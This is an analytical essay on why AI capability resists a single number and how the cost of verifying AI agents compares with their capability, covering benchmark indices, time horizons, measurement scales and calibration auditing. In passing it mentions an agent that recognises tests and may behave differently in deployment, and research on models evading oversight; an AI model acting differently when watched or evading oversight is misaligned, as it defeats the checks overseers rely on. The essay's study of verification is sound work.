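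## Why capability is not one number

Suppose the payment company is choosing between two agents and has tested each on two skills. Agent A scores 80 at repairing code and 40 at explaining its repairs to the staff. Agent B scores 60 and 70. If the two skills count equally, B leads 65 to 60. If repairing code counts three times as much as explaining, A leads 70 to 62.5. The agents tie when repairing code carries 60% of the weight.

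The weights depend on what the company needs, so they can't be worked out from the test results. Without them, neither agent is "more capable". An agent ranks first under every choice of weights only if it is better at every skill. If each agent is better at something, anyone can rank either one first by giving enough weight to what it does better.

Which of two leading AI models scores higher overall can depend on how the tests are weighted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave GPT-6 Astra 167 on its Capabilities Index in September 2026, a record according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. But a table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%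 and Fable 87.8%. Astra leads by one point if the two tests are weighted equally, but Fable leads if Humanity's Last Exam gets more than about 56% of the weight.

Changing the tests in an average can have the same effect as changing the weights. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On version 4.1.1, Astra scored 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol on a revised version.

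A new version of a model can also improve on average but get worse at something a customer needs. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on a separate index for coding agents. Most of the loss came from one test, in which the new model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts.

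### How three single-number measures work

Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and Elo ratings all use an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 when *x* is zero. Of the three measures, one compares a model with a benchmark, one with the length of a task, and one with another model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch's index. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

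score = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best match all the known scores at once.

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. Suppose another model took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%. Its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts a score of about 12% on the hard one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, so they relied heavily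 on this kind of inference.

The prediction assumes that the hard benchmark is two units harder for every model, which won't be true of a model that is unusually good at it. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose the assumption because it is simple. Some of the predictions were clearly wrong. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

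The choice of benchmarks affects this index much as hand-set weights would. Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, while Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score. So splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

The index also leaves out speed and price. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. Epoch set the arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

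To estimate a time horizon, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that, in simplified form, is

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its software and research tasks. At that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

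METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours. If the curve held that far, its 99% horizon would be about three minutes.

Two models can rank in opposite orders on their 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a rival has a 50% horizon of eight hours, compared with ten for the first model, but a β of 1.2, so its success rate falls more sharply around that length. Its 80% horizon is about 3.6 hours, compared with two for the first model. A company that can check many attempts and keep the best might prefer the first model, while one that needs most attempts to succeed would prefer the rival.

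A time horizon also measures little that depends on familiarity with a workplace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do. The estimates are imprecise too. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a difference of 10% or 20% between two models means very little.

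Elo ratings come from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised them to predict the results of games. On the usual scale, the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. For AI models, a "game" is usually a comparison in which someone sees two models' responses to the same request and picks the better one. The winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1271 for building interactive 3D scenes, with people as the judges. If those ratings use the usual Elo scale, Astra should win about 57% of comparisons.

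Elo ratings measure which response people prefer, so a model can win with a wrong answer if its opponent's answer is worse or less persuasive. The ratings are also relative, so if every model improved equally, none would change.

Even a perfect record of wins and losses may not fit on one scale. Suppose people ask three models for writing, code and translations equally often, and the models rank like this:

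| Request | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A | B | C |
| Code | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

Suppose system A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. Elo would give all three the same rating and wrongly predict an even match for every pair.

### The case for one number

Despite these gaps, a model's strong score on one benchmark usually predicts strong scores on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68.

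Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. Someone who knew only a model's overall score could therefore reasonably guess how long a software task it could complete.

Researchers use *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden factors, common to a set of tests, that would explain the correlations between their scores. Psychologists have long used it to study human intelligence, where a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

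Several recent analyses find a stronger general factor in AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and no other factor was larger than would be expected from random data. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) also finds only one factor that passes this test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a related calculation, based on only 19 models and five benchmarks, in which one component accounted for 90% of the variation.

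Other analyses find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the general factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three factors exceed the level expected by chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds five factors in its raw scores. The method can affect how strong the general factor looks. *One Capability or Many?* points out that some methods force the factors to be independent, which hides a strong general factor by splitting it into pieces.

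The smaller components can be meaningful. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general component accounts for about half the variation. Another component separates models good at working as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics, though its statistical significance is borderline. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the next component after the general one accounts for 7% of the variation and separates benchmarks of simpler mathematics and code from those of harder reasoning.

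### Why the general factor may mislead a buyer

A large general factor partly reflects which models the researchers included. Epoch points out that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. But a company choosing an agent usually compares models released within a few months of each other.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark. Across all models ever released, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the specific skill has one of 5. General ability then accounts for

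10² / (10² + 5²) = 80%

of the variation. Among this year's best models, general ability might vary by only 3 points while the specific skills still vary by 5. Its share is then 3² / (3² + 5²), or about 26%. An index could be an excellent guide to progress since 2019 and a poor guide to which current model to buy.

Epoch describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines success on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

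This matters for any skill that developers have not trained their models for. If the payment company has an unusual, decades-old program, a high index score would be good evidence in the deep world that an agent could repair it, but much weaker evidence in the contingent world, where the company would have to rely on tests that use faults from its own code.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders because they don't know what was in the training data. *CogBattery* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test, because it gives 54 models tasks from human psychology that developers probably have less reason to train for. Its largest component accounts for only 39% of the variation, and the analysis keeps two components. Most of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers repeated or divided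 them, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the low percentage. But a battery of different tests can produce a smaller general factor under either hypothesis, so this is weak evidence.

### Differences between domains

METR's time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, and the same model may have a very different horizon on other kinds of tasks. In 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks from several fields. Leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or using websites, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could complete 100-minute programming tasks half the time might reach the same success rate only on one- or two-minute tasks when it had to click through menus.

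A weakness in one small skill may have caused much of this gap. METR cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of the computer-use benchmarks. An agent with this problem could write a correct repair for the payment program and then fail to submit it through the bank's website.

These figures are from early 2025, and models have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a newer version of the same benchmark. But METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

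In some domains a time horizon has no useful meaning. METR found that the length of a video hardly affects how well models answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes, and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that wouldn't mean the model could do 1,000 minutes of human work. A person needn't take much longer to answer questions about a long video, because they can skip to the relevant part.

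A model's results can vary even within what looks like one skill. *DEPART* (2026) tested models in several languages. On language-understanding tests, differences between the models' overall levels accounted for two-thirds of the variation in scores, so an average worked fairly well. On reasoning tests, models typically differed from the overall average by about 6 percentage points, but a particular model doing unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark typically shifted its score by about 12 points. *DEPART* concludes that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading.

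### A profile of ten abilities

One alternative is to report a separate score for each ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence and award up to 10 points for each:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
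|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but their scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. For a company that wants an agent to learn from its past repairs, the zero for memory storage is more useful than the total of 57.

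The profile also has limits. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that solved much harder problems would score no higher in that category. The categories also come from research on people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. In *CogBattery*, the correlation for working-memory tasks was 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, although some other pairs of tasks were more closely related in models than in people.

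Hendrycks and colleagues weight all abilities equally to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would still get nine points from the two, and asks whether a system that retains nothing could be generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring adult-level ability across the whole profile. On that reading, GPT-5's zero for memory storage is enough to make it fail, whatever it scores on the other nine abilities.

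Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but in real work it often can't. Suppose the two payment agents' scores are success rates, and every job needs both a correct repair and a clear explanation. If success at one doesn't affect success at the other, Agent A completes 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of jobs and Agent B completes 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The company should then choose B, even though A had the higher average when code counted three times as much as explanation.

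## What "faster than capability" can mean

Suppose a consultant tells the payment company that the cost of verifying AI systems is growing faster than their capability. The company can't tell whether this is true until the consultant specifies five things:

- The claim. If the company lowers its limit on the agent's rate of misuse from one job in 1,000 to one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean test jobs instead of 3,000. The cost has risen tenfold, but the agent is the same.
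- The confidence. The one-in-1,000 claim takes about 3,000 jobs at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%.
- The verifier. A second AI model may check a repair for much less than an engineer would charge, but miss faults that she would find.
- The unit of cost. If a new test uses ten times as much computation as the old one, and computation has become 20 times cheaper, the cost has risen tenfold in computation but halved in money. It also matters whether the cost is for each repair or for all of them. An agent that makes ten times as many repairs needs ten times as much review, even if each repair is as easy to check as before.
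- The measure of capability. People who rank a set of models in the same order can still disagree about how fast the models are improving, because this depends on the kind of scale they use.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale by how people can change the numbers without losing information:

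| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which thing has more | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
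| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

Percentage growth needs a ratio scale because it divides an increase by a starting value, which depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature rise from 10°C to 20°C is an increase of 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68 degrees), and about 3.5% in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero.

In general, suppose someone replaces each value *x* with *ax* + *b*. The growth from *x*₁ to *x*₂ is then

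*a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*ax*₁ + *b*),

which equals the original growth rate only if *b* is zero. An encyclopedia entry, *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, also uses temperature as an example, and adds that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

An interval scale lets people compare differences. A rise of 10 degrees is twice a rise of 5 degrees in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

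### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch's Capabilities Index is at best an interval scale, because its zero is a convention. Epoch AI first estimates models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a raw scale, where it makes the difficulties add up to zero. It then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, every capability and difficulty would be 100 points lower, but the predicted benchmark results would be the same, because they depend only on the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI warns that absolute values of the index mean nothing by themselves.

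METR measures its time horizon in minutes, which form a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour task in any unit of time.

The two measures give very different growth factors for the same pair of models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), their 50% horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes. Suppose the cost of verifying some claim rose tenfold between these models:

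| Measure of capability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth factor | Did the tenfold cost grow faster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 1.19 | Yes |
| Epoch's index minus 100 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 1.94 | Yes |
| Epoch's index minus 125 | 0.8 | 25.0 | 31 | No |
| METR's 50% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 | No |

Nothing in Epoch's method makes the published zero more correct than one set by subtracting 100 or 125. Subtracting 125 may look like a trick because it gives many older models negative scores, but subtracting 100 would already do so for a few, including Meta's LLaMA-13B.

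Errors in the horizons probably don't explain the disagreement. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind the figures it had published in January. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Even if GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's didn't change, the growth would still be about 49-fold. On METR's older set of tasks, the horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, so they grew about 26-fold. The newer set has its own weakness, because METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. But all of these growth figures are larger than the tenfold rise in cost.

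The index and the horizon also give largely similar estimates of how much the models improved. Epoch AI found that, at the index's launch, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 24.2 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be nearly five doublings, or about 29-fold growth, close to the 26-fold growth on METR's older tasks. The same progress looks slower on the index because a fixed gain in points corresponds to a doubling of the horizon in minutes.

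Epoch's formula can also produce growth factors without choosing a zero point, but they vary by benchmark. It predicts a model's odds on a benchmark, which are its expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%. A gain of 24.2 points multiplies the odds by *e*^(24.2α), where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill. The odds therefore rise about 160-fold on ARC-AGI and sevenfold on WeirdML, so a tenfold rise in cost is slower than the rise in odds on ARC-AGI but faster than the rise on WeirdML.

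Readers can compare one growth rate on the index with another. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This is a ratio of two slopes, so changing the index's zero or unit wouldn't affect it. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, and the ratio of those rates doesn't depend on the zero or unit either. But nobody can say whether 14 points a year is faster than a 50% annual rise in cost, because points and percentages have no common unit.

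### Growth per year and elasticity

The consultant might mean that verification cost grows by a larger percentage each year than capability does. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and a tenfold rise in cost over those 2.4 or so years is about 160% a year. That is faster than the published index, which grew by 7.6% a year, but slower than the horizon, which grew by about 450% a year.

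Annual growth in verification costs can be useful for planning, but it combines several causes. Verification might cost more this year because engineers' wages rose or because the company demanded more confidence, even if newer models were no harder to check.

The consultant might instead mean that the *elasticity* of cost with respect to capability is greater than 1. Elasticity is the percentage rise in cost that accompanies a 1% rise in capability. If *V* is the cost and *K* is capability, it is

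ε = (d*V*/*V*) / (d*K*/*K*).

The average elasticity between two models is the logarithm of the growth factor for cost divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for capability. If cost rises tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, this elasticity is about 13 when capability is measured by Epoch's published index, 3.5 by that index minus 100, and 0.56 by METR's horizon.

Elasticity does not depend on how quickly capability improves. If developers took twice as long to reach the same capability at the same verification cost, annual growth in that cost would slow, but the elasticity would not change. Elasticity is therefore a better guide than annual growth to whether capability itself makes systems more expensive to check, provided that the claim, confidence level, verifier and unit of cost stay the same.

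A ratio scale still doesn't settle which measure of capability to use. Suppose that

*V* = *K*^1.5.

The elasticity is 1.5, so cost grows faster than capability. Now suppose someone else measures capability as *M* = *K*². Since *K* = *M*^0.5,

*V* = (*M*^0.5)^1.5 = *M*^0.75.

The elasticity is now 0.75, so cost grows more slowly than capability. For example, if *K* rises fourfold, from 4 to 16, *M* rises sixteenfold and cost rises eightfold, from 8 to 64.

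Both measures rank models in the same order and are zero for a model with no capability. They are related like the side and the area of a square field. If the side doubles, the area quadruples, so whether the field's "size" has doubled or quadrupled depends on which one "size" refers to. More generally, measuring capability as *K*^*p* divides the elasticity by *p*, so choosing *p* suitably can move any positive elasticity above or below 1.

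According to Stevens, if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares its values, it isn't even an interval scale. A company that uses capability scores only to rank agents could square them and get the same ranking. For that purpose the scores are only ordinal, and they can't support any statement about elasticity.

### A cost curve that bends upward

"Faster than capability" might also mean that each step in capability adds more to the effort of verification than the last one did. On a graph of effort against capability, the curve would bend upward.

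This is a different claim from an elasticity above 1. Suppose the company spends a fixed 100 units on building a test environment and *K*² units on running the tests, for a total cost of 100 + *K*². This curve bends upward everywhere, but its elasticity stays below 1 until *K* reaches 10, because the fixed cost is most of the total until then. At *K* = 5, for example, a 1% rise in capability adds only 0.4% to the cost.

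An upward bend requires an interval scale but not a true zero. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the curve would move sideways and keep its shape. But the bend depends on which steps count as equal. In the earlier example, the same cost can be written as *K*^1.5 or *M*^0.75. As *K* goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, the cost rises by 1.83, then 2.37, then 2.80, so the curve bends upward. As *M* takes the same values, the cost rises by 0.68, then 0.60, then 0.55, so the curve bends downward.

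Whether the cost of checking grows faster than capability can depend on whether capability is measured by METR's horizon or Epoch's index. Suppose checking costs £1 for each minute of a model's horizon. Plotted against the horizon, the cost is a straight line. But if the horizon doubles with every 5 points on the index, so does the cost, and plotted against the index it curves steeply upward. Both graphs are accurate. Epoch AI considers its index linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in its units.

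### Cost greater than the budget

The company may only want to know whether it can afford the checks it needs. Suppose it plans to test three successive versions of its agent:

| Version of the agent | Cost of the required checks | Budget for checking |
|---|---|---|
| First | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Second | £45,000 | £60,000 |
| Third | £90,000 | £70,000 |

The company can afford to verify the first two versions but not the third. It doesn't need a scale of capability to work this out, because it is only comparing amounts in pounds. It could even name the versions without ranking them. To say that verification becomes unaffordable above a certain level of capability, it would need to rank the versions by capability, but it still wouldn't need an interval or ratio scale.

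The company still has to specify the claim, the confidence, the verifier and the unit for measuring the resources used in checking. Money may be the wrong unit if only one engineer understands the bank's systems and she can spend only 200 hours a year on checking, because a bigger budget wouldn't give her more hours.

Whether a company can afford the checks depends on their starting cost and its budget, as well as how fast the cost grows. A cost that doubles with every version may not matter for years if it starts at £10. Even if the cost grows more slowly than capability on every measure, it can still exceed a fixed budget. The budget may also grow, since a more capable agent may earn the company more money and justify more spending on checks.

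This reading also covers claims that no amount of testing can establish, such as a claim about how an agent that recognises every test behaves in the real world. If the company accepts only behavioural evidence, the cost of establishing that claim is effectively infinite, so it exceeds the company's budget even though it has no meaningful growth rate.

### Checking is also a capability

Telling correct repairs from faulty ones is itself a capability. A better model may therefore be better at checking work as well as producing it, and checking may take less effort as capability rises. The useful question may then be whether the ability to produce work is growing faster than the ability to check it.

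Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions too. Judging improved steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but solving ability made little difference to judging on easy ones.

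Checking can also get harder as models improve. Zhou and colleagues found that judges caught fewer of stronger models' mistakes, although they were slightly better at accepting those models' correct answers. All the problems had definite answers, and the strongest models in the study are well behind today's, so the results may not apply to work like reviewing a long repair.

The two abilities can also develop at different times in the same model. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They asked each model either to name the cure or to judge whether a suggested cure was right. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and in most of them the gap closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce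 the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more gradually.

Changing a fact had a different effect. After training on a new cure, the models named it in their answers but judged both the old and the new cure correct, so their checking lagged behind their answers. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this kind of gap between answering and checking from gaps in computation, where a solution may be easier to check than to find, and gaps in matters of taste, so the pattern for facts may not hold for code.

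*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) compared how steeply models' skills at overseeing other models and at evading oversight rise with general ability. Which skill rises more steeply, it found, depends on the task.

The problem of scales can still arise when comparing two abilities. Suppose a model's accuracy at answering questions rises from 20% to 30%, and its accuracy at judging answers rises from 60% to 70%. Answering has improved by a factor of 1.5 and judging by only 1.17. But if half the answers are wrong, a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time. Measured above that baseline, judging accuracy has doubled from 10 points to 20, so it has grown faster than answering. Davidson and colleagues make a similar correction. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the baseline rises to 90%, because a judge who accepts every answer is right that often.

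The company can avoid this difficulty by measuring how many faulty repairs get past its checker, which doesn't require a scale of capability. Suppose an old agent makes a faulty repair 10% of the time and the checker catches 90% of the faults, so 1% of all repairs have undetected faults. A new agent makes half as many faulty repairs, but they are subtler, and the checker catches only 70% of them. Now 1.5% of all repairs have undetected faults. The agent has improved, but the company is worse off if it relies on the same checker.

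### Whether a rough direction is enough for policy

A policymaker might reply that this precision is unnecessary. A government deciding whether to train more AI inspectors may need only a rough idea of where things are heading, not an elasticity.

Work on measurement gives this reply some support. Stevens's rules forbid calculating averages from ordinal scales, but he acknowledged that psychologists often do so and gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise using his scale types to decide which statistical methods people may apply. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the principle behind those types, which is that people should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate way of assigning the numbers. Someone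 can reject this as a general rule for data analysis and still want to know when a particular conclusion depends on the choice of numbers.

The reply works for the claim that more capable models cost more to verify. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on which measure of capability is used, as long as the measures rank the models in the same order. If it is true, it may be reason enough to train more inspectors.

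Whether inspection costs grew "faster than capability" between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on which measure is used, and more accurate data would not change that. The comparison also doesn't help a government decide what to do. If costs are rising but inspectors can still afford the checks, the government can carry on as before. If the next generation of models will need more inspection than the budget allows, it has to find more money, accept weaker evidence or restrict how people use the models. For that decision, a rough forecast of costs and budgets is more useful than a precise growth rate for capability.

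The policymaker could defend a narrower statement by naming a measure and explaining why it matters. For example, METR explains the time horizon in terms of how much human labour AI systems can replace, rather than how long they can work independently. Comparing review time with the horizon therefore shows what share of the saved labour goes into checking. If review took one minute for a 3.5-minute task and ten minutes for a 214-minute task, it would fall from 29% of the human working time to about 5%. If review time grew faster than the horizon for long enough, checking the work would eventually take longer than doing it by hand.

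## Published results on the growth of verification cost

If the company asks for evidence, the consultant might cite four recent works. One proves theorems about how many answers an auditor has to check, one rates AI models as overseers, one is an economic theory, and one follows the programmers at a software company. They concern different claims and different costs, so they can't all support the same statement.

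### Checking an agent's stated confidence

Suppose the payment agent states its confidence in every repair. The agent is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the repairs it gives 90% confidence should be correct. The engineer could then concentrate on the repairs with low confidence. If only 85% of the repairs given 90% confidence are correct, the gap at that level is 5 percentage points. *Miscalibration* is the average size of this gap over all repairs, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

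In the preprint *The Verification Tax* (2026), independent researcher Jason Wang calculates how many labelled items an auditor needs to check calibration. A labelled item is an answer that someone has marked right or wrong. Wang summarises the result as "better models are harder to audit".

This is because a good model's mistakes are rare. Suppose the agent claims 99.9% confidence in every repair, and the engineer wants to know whether its error rate is 0.1%, as this implies, or 0.2%. If she checks 100 repairs, she will probably find no errors in either case. She would expect one or two errors in 1,000 repairs, and ten or twenty in 10,000.

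In general, let *e* be the error rate and δ the miscalibration she wants to detect. Among *m* answers she expects about *me* errors, and chance moves this number up or down by about √(*me*). Miscalibration changes it by *m*δ. She can notice the change only if *m*δ is larger than √(*me*), so she needs about

*m* ≈ *e*/δ²

labelled answers. To detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself, she sets δ equal to *e* and needs about 1/*e*. She would need several times this number to be confident of the result, but the multiple stays roughly the same as *e* falls.

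Estimating the size of the miscalibration can take far more labels, because the gap may differ between confidence levels. An agent might be overconfident when it claims 99% and underconfident when it claims 80%, and these errors could cancel in an overall average. The engineer therefore sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and measures accuracy in each bin.

The bins have to be narrow enough that the gap hardly changes within a bin. If the gap changes by at most *L* points for each point of confidence, the bins should be about δ/*L* wide, so she needs about *L*/δ of them. Each bin needs about *e*/δ² labelled answers, for the same reason as before. The total is

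*m* ≈ (*L*/δ) × (*e*/δ²) = *Le*/δ³.

If δ = *e* and *L* = 1, this is 1/*e*². Wang proves that no method can do much better in the worst case if the auditor labels randomly chosen answers.

### How the verdict depends on the measure

The following numbers leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the cost grows rather than how much to budget:

| Error rate *e* | Accuracy | 1/*e* | Labels to detect miscalibration of size *e* | Labels to estimate it to within *e* |
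|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Growth factor | 1.11 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

If capability means accuracy, the costs of detection and estimation both grow much faster than capability. The cost of detection rises 100-fold while accuracy rises by 11%, an elasticity of about 44. If capability means 1/*e*, the average number of answers per mistake, the cost of detection grows in proportion to capability, and the cost of estimation grows with its square.

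The result also depends on requiring more precision as the model improves. If the company only needs to know the miscalibration to within one percentage point, whatever the error rate, then δ stays fixed at 0.01. With *L* at 1, the formula gives 100,000 labels for an agent with a 10% error rate and 10,000 for one with a 1% error rate, so auditing the better agent takes a tenth as many labels. Wang's appendix includes both figures.

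Wang calls verification "meaningful" only when the tolerance shrinks along with the error rate. This definition suits a company that needs to know whether an agent fails once or twice in 1,000 jobs, because a tolerance of one percentage point would be too coarse to distinguish the two. But it also means that auditors must establish a stricter claim about a better agent, which accounts for some of the extra work.

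The figure of a million labels may also be too high. Wang's proof assumes that answers spread over a range of confidence levels, with errors about as rare as *e* throughout it. A well-calibrated agent with an error rate of 0.1% can't meet this assumption over a wide range. Its average confidence must be 99.9%, so at most one answer in ten can have a confidence below 99%. Most of the 1,000 bins would be almost empty, and the engineer could merge them without losing much precision. For such an agent, the verification cost could be much closer to 1/*e* than to 1/*e*². The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its introduction gives growth of 1/*e*² but its theorem relating verification cost to model size guarantees only 1/*e*.

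### Choosing which answers to label

An auditor can reduce the number of labels she needs by choosing which confidence levels to test, a method called *active querying*. She first labels a few answers at each of many levels to find out where the agent is overconfident or underconfident. She then uses the remaining labels at the levels where the direction is clear. Knowing the directions lets her add up the gaps between confidence and accuracy with the correct signs, so the chance errors at different levels largely cancel out.

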